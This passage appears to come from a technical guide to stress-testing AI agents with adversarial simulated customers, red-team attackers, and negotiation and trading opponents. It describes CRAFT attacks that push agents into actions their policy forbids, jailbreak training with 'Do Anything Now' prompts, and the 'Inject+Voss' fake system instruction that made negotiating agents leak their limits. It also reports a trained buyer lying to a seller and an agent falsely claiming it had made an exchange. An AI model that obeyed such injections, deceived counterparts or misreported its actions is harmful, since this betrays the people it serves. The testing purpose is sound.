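The abstract's main figures agree with the detailed results. For gemini-3.8-flash on retail, the fall from 0.320 to 0.100 is 69%. For gpt-5.6-sol, which appears only in a separate experiment, pass^4 fell from 0.296 to 0.112, or 62%. The introduction gives an average fall of 70%. The average is about 69% across the eight rows with a baseline above zero, and the ninth row cannot fall because it starts at zero. That average includes two falls of 100%, one of them from a baseline of only 0.076.

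On MultiWOZ, the hand-written customer who asks for unavailable services hurt all three agents' performance more than StressSim did. Sharma and colleagues point out that fewer of that customer's first attempts were valid, with rates of 80% and 84% for two of the agents. But the rate was 98% with gemini-3.8-flash, and pass^4 counts only valid conversations. A tester should therefore run both kinds of customer, as with the wrestling robots.

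The effect of the penalty is less certain. When Sharma and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 10 to 2 on MultiWOZ, pass^4 for kimi-k2.6 fell from 0.420 to 0.340, and valid first attempts fell from 98% to 90%. They interpret this as a trade-off between damage and validity. But the published algorithm scores each instruction on a single conversation, so any penalty above 1 ranks the candidates in the same order. Some of the difference may be chance, unless the model that rewrites the instructions responded to the size of the scores.

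### Whether StressSim's failures were avoidable

The strongest evidence that these customers are manageable comes from giving them to another agent. Customer instructions optimised against gemini-3.8-flash cut that agent's pass^4 on retail to 0.100. With the same instructions, gpt-5.6-sol scored 0.304, about the same as its 0.296 with the standard customer. Because gpt-5.6-sol is the reference agent in the regret calculation, its score suggests that many of gemini-3.8-flash's failures were avoidable. The result also shows that testers cannot expect customers optimised against one agent to expose many additional failures in another.

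The validity judgements are less reliable because they come from language models. Two people checked 100 conversations, about half of which the judge had marked invalid. On overall validity, their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) was 0.68 and 0.84 with the judge, and 0.84 with each other. On whether the customer had supplied all the necessary information, the judge's agreement with one of them was only 0.34. The judge tended to reject conversations that people accepted, which makes the reported failures more trustworthy.

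A search can still learn to exploit a fixed judge. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that using a fixed judge of naturalness could make simulated users easier to tell from real ones. This is another reason to examine a sample of the failures by hand.

One of StressSim's failures was clearly the agent's fault, while another was less clear. In the first, the customer with the broken chair chose a replacement and confirmed the exchange. The agent said it had made the exchange, but the database showed that it had exchanged the chair for the same item. In the second, a MultiWOZ task, a customer who had just booked a restaurant for Sunday asked for a time after 16:45 on Monday without saying they meant a train. The agent moved the restaurant booking to Monday. A careful clerk would have checked before changing a confirmed booking, but the message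 was confusing, perhaps because the speaker sees only the plan and not the conversation.

### Personas that carry over to new tasks

StressSim optimises a separate customer for each task, so its results show how badly each task can go, but not how an agent would handle one kind of difficult customer. Xie and colleagues instead look for a single persona that causes trouble throughout a domain. Their method, TIPER, develops personas on one group of tasks, chooses among them on a second and runs the final test on a third.

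A language model reads conversations with the current persona and rewrites the persona to exploit any weakness it finds in the agent. The search rejects a new persona if too many of the failures it causes come from the customer breaking the task. It discards an older persona only when another is at least as damaging on every task and more damaging on at least one, or when there are too many personas to store. A persona that exposes an unusual weakness therefore has a chance of being kept.

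On the final test, the chosen persona lowered GPT-5.4's average score in all 12 settings, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. At most 2.5% of the agent's failures with this persona involved a critical error by the simulated customer, compared with up to 21.4% with the other customers. Since the search never used the test tasks, these results are better evidence than StressSim's that a weakness will recur on new requests. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the agent. In mathematics tasks, a separate search lowered GLM-5.2's score by only 0.8 points.

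### Branching from the middle of a conversation

Most service conversations begin with the same few steps, such as checking the customer's identity, and repeating them wastes computation. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the complete state of the conversation and its database before each customer message. A language model then picks the message whose replacement would most change what the agent does. It writes three alternatives meant to keep the customer's goal, and the simulation resumes from the saved state with the one least similar to the original.

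The researchers compared 12 full conversations per task with eight full conversations and four such branches. Branching raised the number of failures found per 100,000 tokens written by the agent from 13.6 to 16.2. The average number of tasks per domain with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81. That number fell to 75 when the simulated customer carried on from the chosen point without a directed alternative, so most of the wider coverage came from the directed messages.

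A later check of airline conversations found that 25.3% of the directed messages missed the customer's assigned intent, compared with 28.1% of the simulator's ordinary messages. A tester would therefore have to remove many doubtful cases before attributing failures to the agent. Branches also start where a model predicts trouble, so the share of branches that fail does not estimate how often the agent will fail in use.

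### Customers who want what the policy forbids

StressSim's customers are difficult but honest about what they are entitled to. Other customers may try to get a refund or cancellation that the company's policy forbids. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes CRAFT, an opponent built at IBM to play these customers. One language model identifies the parts of the policy relevant to the request, others plan what the customer should claim and avoid mentioning, and another conducts the conversation. CRAFT is a designed opponent rather than a trained one, because it does not learn from earlier attempts.

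An agent can fail a τ-bench task by making a mistake that doesn't benefit a dishonest customer. The researchers therefore adapted τ-bench into τ-break, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out a forbidden action that the customer wanted. To find such actions in the airline tasks, they ran an agent without a policy and checked by hand everything it did beyond the correct actions, which produced 20 cases. They made another 30 cases from retail tasks by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions.

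CRAFT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts against GPT-4o on the airline cases. A simulated customer who made the forbidden request without a strategy succeeded in 42.5%, and a generic prompt for overriding a chatbot's safeguards succeeded in 35.0%. When CRAFT had four attempts at each case, it succeeded at least once in 17 of the 20 cases (85.0%). On the retail cases, CRAFT succeeded in only 2.5% of attempts against GPT-4o, but in 31.7% against Qwen2.5, the weakest of the five agents.

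CRAFT had the full policy document, and its success on the airline cases fell from 70.0% to 55.0% without the component that analyses the document. Customers could have the same access when a company publishes its rules, but the results may exaggerate the risk when it doesn't. Repeating the relevant rules to the agent before each reply reduced violations, yet over four attempts CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of cases on average. All five agents used models from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

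### Training attackers against fixed and changing defenders

Most evidence on the other two generators comes from *red-teaming* chatbots, where an attacker tries to elicit harmful answers. Reinforcement learning tends to make these attackers repetitive. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that attackers trained with several existing methods converged on prompts from a single category of harm. Its own method, which moves the attacker from easy targets to harder ones, found successful prompts in 6 of 11 categories.

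In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks stay varied when the defender keeps changing. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and as the defender, it answers. In both roles, it reasons privately before writing. Another model judges the result. The attacker wins by getting the defender to answer harmfully or to refuse a harmless request, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

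The co-trained attacker's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The co-trained attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks, while the other used a single tactic in 86.3%. Training against a fixed defender also led the attacker to drift from the requests it was supposed to rewrite, so some of its successes would fail a validity check. Without private reasoning, the co-trained attacker was the least varied of the three, so co-training alone did not produce the variety.

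The researchers also compared training a defender with a co-trained attacker to training it on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The harmful answers are responses to disguised requests from WildJailbreak and to a separate set of "Do Anything Now" prompts. The last column is the model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of ordinary instruction-following.

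| Training of the defender | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, Do Anything Now | Instruction-following win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Co-trained attacker | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, plus ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Co-trained attacker, plus ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

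Co-training gave the better defence on WildJailbreak in both comparisons. Both kinds of training harmed instruction-following until the researchers added ordinary conversations, but the co-trained defender then lost its advantage on the other prompts. The training requests also came from WildJailbreak, so it is the more favourable of the two tests.

Co-training does not reliably keep attacks varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a co-trained attacker came to use only a narrow set of framings, and its defender struggled with unfamiliar attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing in three runs with an attacker rewarded only for success. After 24 updates, attacks on the same target were 61% to 63% as varied as they had been at the start, while success rates had risen sharply. In two runs variety first increased, so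 a shorter experiment could have suggested the opposite. Each run generated 36,864 training attacks, far more than StressSim's 1,000 conversations for a set of tasks, although each attack was a single message.

These results are compatible with the comparison by Liu and colleagues. Tava had no attacker trained against a fixed defender, and such an attacker's attacks might have become even less varied. The studies also measured variety differently, and Self-RedTeam rewarded the attacker for preserving the original request as well as for winning.

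Co-training has also been used for service tasks. *EAU* (2026) develops the environment, the agent and the simulated user together and evaluates the resulting agent on τ²-bench. This is harder to apply to a finished agent, because the simulated user learns to beat a training copy that no longer matches the original. A tester can save the simulated user at several stages of co-training and run every saved version against the frozen original, since an early version may exploit a weakness that the copy has since lost.

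## Testing a negotiation agent before release

Price negotiation is easier to score than most customer service. Once the tester has set the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept, the tester can calculate each side's gain from the agreed price, and nobody has to judge the conversation. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to a press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026).

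### Drawing the cases

A party's *reservation price* is the worst price it should accept. It depends on the party's *outside option*, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 but can get the same good elsewhere for 80. Going elsewhere leaves him 20 better off, so he should pay no more than 80 here. For each case, the tester draws a value or cost and an outside option for each side, works out the two reservation prices, and tells each agent only its own reservation price. The gap between the two prices is the *bargaining room*.

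Some test cases should set the buyer's maximum price below the seller's minimum, so that the right outcome is no deal. An agent that has learned to be agreeable may make a deal anyway. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for such cases in training a buyer on Amazon price records. It uses 802 products for training and keeps another 128 for the final test.

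The tester then varies the conditions of the talks, starting with the deadline and the number of rivals on each side. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) describes nine markets that the tester can use. One has a single seller, one allows payment in instalments, and one gives the seller a bad reputation. In all but the simplest market, either side may misrepresent the goods. Several markets also have a version in which the buyer can switch to a substitute product.

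A tester can also easily vary who opens and at what price. In the simplest of these markets, a gemini-1.5-pro buyer paid an average of $445 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, $432 when the seller opened at $520, and $423 when the buyer opened. Oh and colleagues suggest that a buyer who moves first may have an advantage. But the smaller gemini-1.5-flash paid $481, $476 and $486 in the same three conditions, so opening did not help it. Both models are old, so a tester should measure the effect on the agent being tested.

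### Running the test

The procedure is the one for any frozen agent, with some changes for bargaining:

1. Freeze the tested agent, including its written instructions.
2. Draw the cases and set some aside for the final test.
3. Train an opponent in the other role and reward it with its own surplus. If the tested agent both buys and sells, train at least one opponent for each role.
4. Train or choose a reference agent for the tested agent's role.
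5. Train more opponents with other deadlines, numbers of rivals and starting instructions, and save copies along the way.
6. Run every opponent against the tested agent and the reference agent on the cases set aside.

Liu and colleagues reward their buyer with its share of the bargaining room. If $B$ is the buyer's budget, $C$ the seller's cost and $P$ the agreed price, the reward is

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|},$$

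limited to the range from −1 to 1. In the earlier sale, a price of 65 gives the buyer 35 of the 40 available, a reward of 0.875. Talks that end without a deal earn 0, and an offer above the budget ends the talks with a reward of −1. An opponent with this reward ignores weaknesses that hurt both sides, as the seller who walked away showed, so the tester should also train some opponents by regret. Rewarding surplus alone can also pull an opponent's language away from how people write.

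Their simulation intercepted any offer the frozen seller made below its cost, so that the buyer could not learn to profit from such errors. This makes sense for training a good buyer, but it would spoil a test of the seller, because an offer below cost is one of the failures the tester is looking for. The tester should therefore enforce limits only on the opponent.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
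|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | Deals as a share of the cases with room for one | Talks that fail although both sides could gain |
| Wrong deals | Deals as a share of the cases with no room | An agent that closes at any price |
| Surplus share | The agent's gain divided by the bargaining room, over deals only | Weak haggling |
| Value left unclaimed | The bargaining room in failed talks, plus any joint gain that a better package would have added | Stubbornness, or poor trades between issues |
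| Breaches | Share of talks in which the agent makes or accepts an offer beyond its limit | Losses that the agent's instructions forbid |
| Leaks | Share of talks in which the agent states its limit or makes it easy to guess | Information a counterpart can use |

No single measure is enough to evaluate a negotiation agent. Suppose two sellers each negotiate with ten buyers, and each deal would produce a gain of 40 for buyer and seller to split. One seller closes all ten deals and takes 30% of the gain, earning 120. The other closes five deals and takes 60%, also earning 120. But the second seller's five failed deals lose 200, half the possible gain, and those five buyers get nothing.

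Searching an agent's messages for its limit will miss some leaks. An agent that opens close to its limit also reveals it, as the buyer in the Amazon study did before training. One way to measure this is to have a language model guess the limit from the first few messages, then compare its accuracy with that of guesses based only on public facts such as the list price.

People also care about more than surplus. Oh and colleagues had 180 people compare pairs of bargaining dialogues and choose the better one. Profit predicted these choices less well than a score that combined the buyer's surplus, how far the price had fallen from the opening ask, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the combined score reached 0.80 and profit reached 0.68. The match with the buyer's wishes had the largest weight of the three components. However,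 the participants were judging conversations between language models and had no money of their own at stake.

### Language models trained to bargain

Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the buyer against a frozen copy of the same model as the seller. This setup is victim-play, although they used it to train a better buyer. The training method compares several attempts at the same negotiation and reinforces those that did better than the rest.

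The buyer's behaviour changed several times during training. Over the first 12 rounds it learned to open with very low offers. From round 12 to round 20 it asked for too much, the seller kept refusing, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little and began closing deals again. After round 30 its offers dropped once more, but about 90% of talks still ended in a deal. Stopping training too early could have hidden the weakness, as with the attack on KataGo.

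The table shows the average reward for each of three buyers. The first column is for the ordinary seller on products kept out of training, and the second is for a GPT-5.4 seller that the trained buyer had not negotiated with before. The other sellers had instructions to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost everything.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | GPT-5.4 seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
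|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained | 0.766 | 0.408 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Qwen3, untrained | 0.013 | −0.274 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.182 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |

The trained buyer earned about half as much against a GPT-5.4 seller as against the seller it had trained with. The GPT-5.4 buyer's reward fell by an even larger proportion, so the new seller was probably tougher. Much of what the trained buyer had learned probably carried over, rather than being specific to one seller.

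Despite its success, the trained buyer reached a deal with the GPT-5.4 seller in only 75.0% of talks, compared with 91.4% for the GPT-5.4 buyer. The published surplus share for this test is 0.408, the same as the average reward. That cannot be right if the share covers only completed deals, because a quarter of the talks failed. The figure probably counts failed talks as zero. If so, the trained buyer took about 54% of the surplus in the talks that ended in a deal.

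Against the unyielding seller, GPT-5.4 earned nothing, but the trained buyer's 0.117 shows that there was something to gain.

Liu and colleagues credit the later improvement to persuasion because talks grew longer while the deal rate held up, but they did not test the buyer sending the same prices without the words. In their example, the trained buyer had a budget of $56, opened at $10, and closed at $30 after falsely telling the seller it could "go no higher". The reward contained no penalty for lying, so anyone who plans to release such a buyer, rather than only use it as an opponent, needs to test for honesty separately.

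*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then used the same buyer as an opponent by having a seller negotiate with three frozen copies of it at once. The seller could send seven messages in all and at most three to any one buyer, so it had to choose whom to pursue. One buyer's budget was always at or above the list price, and the other two had smaller budgets. Every buyer opened at 25% to 30% of the list price whatever its budget, so the opening offers revealed little.

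Before training, the seller made or accepted an offer below its cost in about a quarter of talks. After 12 training steps, that fell to about 0.5%. After 72 steps, the seller earned an average reward of 0.580, measured as a share of the gap between cost and list price, and 99.5% of its deals were with the richest buyer. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning earned 0.123 and never went below cost. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, went below cost in 35.9% of talks.

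A harder test had five buyers, budgets drawn from one wide range, and no control over opening offers. The trained seller's reward fell to 0.540 and GPT-5.1's rose to 0.400, so the trained seller earned about 1.35 times as much as GPT-5.1, down from nearly five times. The share of deals with the richest buyer fell to 70.7%. In 63.7% of these cases the richest buyer had also made the highest opening offer, so a seller that simply chose the highest opening bidder would have picked the richest buyer almost as often.

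All the buyers in this test came from three checkpoints of one training run, and the seller had trained against one of the three. The result shows that the seller can cope with different rules and budgets, but it gives little evidence of how the seller would handle buyers with a different style. A tester who wants unfamiliar opponents should start separate training runs, preferably from different base models.

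### Knowing what the other side wants

Telling an opponent model the tested agent's preferences may not make it a stronger opponent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that this information does not reliably help the side that gets it. In the study, two copies of a large Qwen3 model negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery date, interior and warranty. One agent, both or neither saw a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each agent's result was scored from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract.

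| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. With 100 negotiations per condition, the buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss could be.

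By the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the other side's priorities in their written reasoning with an accuracy above 0.7, but they did not use this information to trade. A good negotiator gives way on something the other side values and asks for something in return, but these agents often got nothing back. When sellers gave up their preferred car model or interior, the final price was, on average, within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way instead. The first price anyone mentioned predicted the final price much better than either side's actual priorities did.

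Cosentino and colleagues also required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Informed agents then failed to reach a deal in 20% of talks, up from 13%, and the deals they did reach were no more efficient.

A tester cannot assume that an informed opponent is dangerous. The tested agent may also describe its counterpart correctly in its reasoning, but this is not evidence of skill.

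An opponent can make better use of what it knows by trying out its moves first. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that negotiates repeatedly with the same counterpart. A language model reads their earlier talks and imitates the counterpart. The agent drafts several different strategies, tries each one against the imitation, and uses the one with the best outcome. The researchers report significant gains over repeated negotiations without retraining any model, so this is an inexpensive way to generate an opponent when the tester can only talk to the agent being tested.

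The method borrows from smooth fictitious play, in which a player tracks the other side's average behaviour and plays a slightly randomised best response to it. Over $T$ rounds of a game with a fixed list of moves, the player's total shortfall compared with the best single strategy grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and against a frozen agent the player's earnings approach those of a best response. In open conversation, the player can only approximate the other side's average behaviour and the best response to it, and the guarantee no longer holds.

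### Rivals and scarcity in a freight market

An agent can bargain well and still lose the customer to a rival. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simulated market of shippers with goods to send and carriers with trucks. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, and each side has six turns. Carriers know the usual price range for a route, while shippers have only a rough estimate.

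A matching step then pairs shippers with carriers. Each shipper first proposes to the carrier with which it agreed on the lowest price. Each carrier keeps the best-paying proposal so far and rejects the others, and the rejected shippers try their next choice. An agreed deal may therefore not go through, and an agent without a match earns 0.

Nine frozen programs played both roles. Two followed hand-written rules, one sampled guesses about the other side's limit, and two calculated the offer with the highest expected payoff. Two others were trained to imitate the better of the calculating programs, and the last two were trained with reinforcement learning. In the balanced market, all nine were on both sides for 400 negotiations. To create scarcity, the researchers removed two programs from one side, testing all 36 pairs with 12 negotiations each.

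The table gives results for six of the carriers. The margin is the agreed price minus the route's average price, or 0 if the negotiation ended without a match.

| Carrier program | Match rate, balanced | Match rate, carriers scarce | Match rate, shippers scarce | Mean margin, balanced | Mean margin, carriers scarce | Mean margin, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, trained without rivals | 62% | 84% | 16% | $90.4 | $142.0 | $40.8 |
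| Reinforcement learning, trained with rivals | 92% | 93% | 92% | $28.7 | $35.5 | $36.4 |
| Imitation, with a learned rule for accepting | 79% | 84% | 62% | $98.5 | $111.9 | $65.1 |
| Calculated offers, improved version | 80% | 91% | 69% | $83.5 | $113.8 | $64.4 |
| Sampled guesses | 69% | 82% | 23% | $71.4 | $115.2 | $30.6 |
| Simplest hand-written rules | 93% | 93% | 94% | −$45.8 | −$18.5 | −$62.1 |

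The program trained without rivals had negotiated with one opponent at a time, and its reward had depended only on the closing price. It had never lost an agreed deal to a cheaper competitor. In testing, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell to 16% when customers were scarce. Testing it only when carriers were scarce would have made it look like the best carrier in the market.

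A higher match rate did not always mean higher earnings. This program had a match in only 16% of negotiations but still earned slightly more on average than the one trained with rivals, which had a match in 92%. It made roughly $250 on each deal that survived. The simplest program had the highest match rate but lost money on its deals.

The program trained with rivals did badly because it asked for too little. In one traced round as a shipper, it opened by offering about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carriers accepted at once. It earned less than all eight other shippers both in the balanced market and when shippers were scarce. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to an input that shows how well the program's other talks are going. During training it had only one negotiation at a time, so the input stayed at a neutral value and the program had no chance to learn to hold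 out when other talks were going well. In the tournament it had several negotiations, but its code reset the input to the neutral value before every decision.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, since nobody has retrained the program with a working input. Its training also penalised failed talks and lost matches, which may have made it agree too readily. The results also don't show that training with rivals kept its match rate steady, because the hand-written programs were just as steady without any training. An easy precaution for testers is to compare the values each input takes in training with the values it takes in use.

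The researchers also entered nine openly available language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each played 40 negotiations per role alongside the simplest rule-based program, the improved calculating program and the better imitator. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the calculating program and the imitator, the two strongest rivals, and the other four were inconclusive.

Against the simplest program, the language models lost ten comparisons and won four, but two of those wins mean little because the winning models got a match in only 38% and 3% of negotiations. They mostly scored 0, while the rule-based carrier lost $61 on average. Llama 3.3 did best, making an average profit of $1,264 as a shipper. That was more than any of its rivals made, though the difference could be chance. The largest DeepSeek model got a match in only 2.5% of negotiations because its replies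 kept hitting a 90-second time limit on the researchers' single workstation.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each had a single fixed prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence about current agents. The prices were synthetic and no people took part. All four authors disclose that they work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight negotiation, and they have published their code and logs. Their significance tests do not account for the correlation between prices in successive negotiations, so the smaller differences deserve some caution.

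Which strategy wins depends heavily on the cases. Since 2010, programs have competed in the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, usually bargaining in pairs over several issues, with each side's payoff a weighted sum. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues recount Dave de Jonge's 2022 finding that a strategy called MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four years of the contest, even though it neither models its opponent nor learns anything. It succeeded because the standard cases have regularities that a simple strategy can exploit. In the freight market, the simplest carriers came last, but the more elaborate programs did not have an advantage in both roles. The improved calculator and the better imitator ranked seventh and eighth of nine among shippers in the balanced market.

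A tester should run a very simple strategy on the chosen cases before training any opponents. If the trained opponents later do no better, either the training has failed or the cases are too regular for the tester to tell good negotiators from bad ones.

### Opponents designed by many people

Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that for every bargaining policy there is some opponent against which it earns only a tiny fraction of what was possible, and that this fraction shrinks as the number of possible messages grows. The proof allows very strange opponents, but the team also tested more ordinary ones. They gave language models seven different sets of instructions, such as being cunning, desperate, fair-minded or fully rational, and none did best against all the others. A good result against one negotiating style is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will do against the rest.

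One way to get opponents with many negotiating styles is to have many people write their instructions. In a competition led by MIT researchers, entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another in a round-robin. According to GlobeNewswire, the agents held over 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. The results appeared in PNAS in 2026. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, covers about 120,000 negotiations and explains that entrants could revise their instructions over several rounds.

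Agents designed to be warm consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its counterparts often walked away, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, and also to use everything it learned by listening to get the best deal it could. It reached agreements, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied.

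The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so some of the warm agents' success may have had other causes. For example, entrants who thought of using warmth may have written better instructions in general. The overall winner, "NegoMate", stood out for its preparation. Before each of nearly 400 negotiations, it analysed its role and goals, weighed each issue, and set the point at which it would walk away.

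Even so, the result is a reason not to test only against ruthless opponents. Such opponents cause many negotiations to break down, so the test mostly measures whether the agent will walk away from a bad deal. An agent that reliably walks away would pass, even though it might reveal its lowest price to a sympathetic opponent. Training an opponent on surplus will not necessarily make it warm. The Amazon buyer learned to make very low offers and stand firm because its frozen seller kept talking, whereas many agents in the competition would have left. A tester should therefore write some friendly, manipulative opponents by hand, or start some training runs from instructions like those of "Therapist 2.0".

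The competition also produced an attack that works only on software. "Inject+Voss" sent its counterpart a fake system instruction to list three offers, from opening to final, and promised that the answer would "not be visible to me". Counterparts that complied revealed how much they would concede, and Inject+Voss did very well at claiming value. Anyone who can type a message can try this attack, so a validity constraint should not exclude it. It is also quick to add to any test for leaks.

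An agent may also negotiate with the same counterpart more than once. In the study of repeated negotiation, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times and could see the record of their earlier negotiations. An agent usually did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five. A supplier who learns from past negotiations can easily exploit an agent that does not. Some test opponents should therefore keep their memory from one negotiation to the next, while the tested agent runs as it would when deployed.

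In all of these experiments, programs negotiated with other programs. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, warns that what works against an AI agent and what works against a person "are not the same thing". An injected instruction would only confuse a human buyer, and a person may take offence at a final offer that a language model would answer. If the agent will negotiate with people, the tester should also have people bargain with it before release, ideally for real money.

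## Testing a trading agent before release

A trading agent deals with many other traders at once and rarely knows who they are. It sends orders to an exchange, which matches them with other traders' orders, so an opponent can hurt the agent without communicating with it directly. A tester can train an opponent that controls market conditions, or one that trades in the same market as the agent.

### Order books, market making and inventory

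An exchange keeps an *order book* for each asset, which lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. A *limit order* sets a price and waits in the book. A *market order* trades at once at the best available price. The *bid* is the highest price a buyer offers, the *ask* is the lowest price a seller will take, and the *spread* is the gap between them. The *mid-price* is halfway between the bid and the ask.

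A *market maker* posts limit orders to buy and to sell, and tries to earn the spread between them. Suppose the mid-price is 100 and the market maker bids 99.33 and asks 100.67. If one trader sells to it and another buys from it before the price moves, it earns 1.34. But orders often arrive on one side only. If the market maker has bought ten units and sold none, it loses 50 when the price falls by 5, about as much as it earns from 37 such pairs of trades. *Adverse selection* makes this *inventory risk* worse, because traders with better information sell to the market maker just before the price falls.

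Developers can test a trading agent by replaying past market data and calculating what it would have earned, but this overstates the profits of any agent whose orders are large enough to move the price. *Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) explains that the recorded traders acted without the agent present, so they cannot respond to its orders. If the agent sells a large block of shares, the next recorded buyers still arrive at the old price. In a real market, the sale would push the price down, and some buyers would lower their bids or withdraw them.

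Each asset also has only one recorded history. Jain, Firoozye and colleagues (2023) warn in *Limit Order Book Simulations* that a strategy fitted to that history may fail on new data. And the traders in that history weren't trying to beat the agent being tested.

### An opponent that controls the market

Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned a standard model of market making into a zero-sum game. The market maker plays against an adversary that sets the market's conditions. The mid-price $Z$ changes at each step by

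$$Z_{n+1}=Z_n+b\,\Delta t+\sigma W_n,$$

where $b$ is the *drift*, or trend, $\sigma$ is the volatility and $W_n$ is a random number with mean zero and variance $\Delta t$. If the market maker quotes at a distance $\delta$ from the mid-price, other traders fill its orders on that side at the rate

$$\lambda(\delta)=A\,e^{-k\delta}.$$

With $A=140$ and $\delta=1$, raising $k$ from 1.5 to 1.75 cuts the rate from 31.2 to 24.3 fills per unit of time. A game lasts one unit of time, divided into 200 steps. At each step, the adversary chooses three values within fixed bounds.

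| Parameter | What it controls | Ordinary market | Adversary's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ | Trend in the price | 0 | −5 to 5 |
| $A$ | How often market orders arrive | 140 | 105 to 175 |
| $k$ | How quickly fills fall off with distance | 1.5 | 1.125 to 1.875 |

The formula shows how much harm the adversary can do by reducing trade. Each fill earns the market maker $\delta$, so one side of its quotes earns $A\delta e^{-k\delta}$ per unit of time, which is greatest at $\delta=1/k$. In the ordinary market, both sides together can earn at most about 68.7 on average. If the adversary chooses the lowest $A$ and the highest $k$, the limit falls to 41.2. No market maker could earn more on average in those conditions, so this drop is not evidence of a flaw in the tested agent.

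Drift is different because it only hurts an agent that holds inventory. At a drift of −5, an agent that holds ten units throughout the game loses 50, while one that keeps its inventory near zero loses almost nothing. When the adversary controlled drift alone, it learned to push the price down as fast as it could whenever the market maker held stock, and up whenever the market maker was *short* (had sold units it did not own).

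Spooner and Savani also solved a one-step version of the game and found the same behaviour at equilibrium. The market maker's best reply is to bid at a distance of $1/k-b$ and ask at $1/k+b$, where $b$ is now the expected price change over the step. When the price is falling, it moves its bid away and its ask closer, so it buys less and sells more. (The published formula has the sign of $b$ reversed, which contradicts the payoff it comes from.)

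The table shows how market makers trained in different conditions did over 100,000 games in the ordinary market. The fourth column is the mean divided by the standard deviation, a form of the *Sharpe ratio*, which measures reward per unit of risk.

| Trained in | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Sharpe ratio | Standard deviation of final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
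| Markets drawn at random within the bounds | 66.7 | 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 |
| Adversary controls $A$ | 66.9 | 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 |
| Adversary controls $k$ | 66.9 | 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 |
| Adversary controls drift | 65.5 | 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary market, with a penalty for inventory | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |

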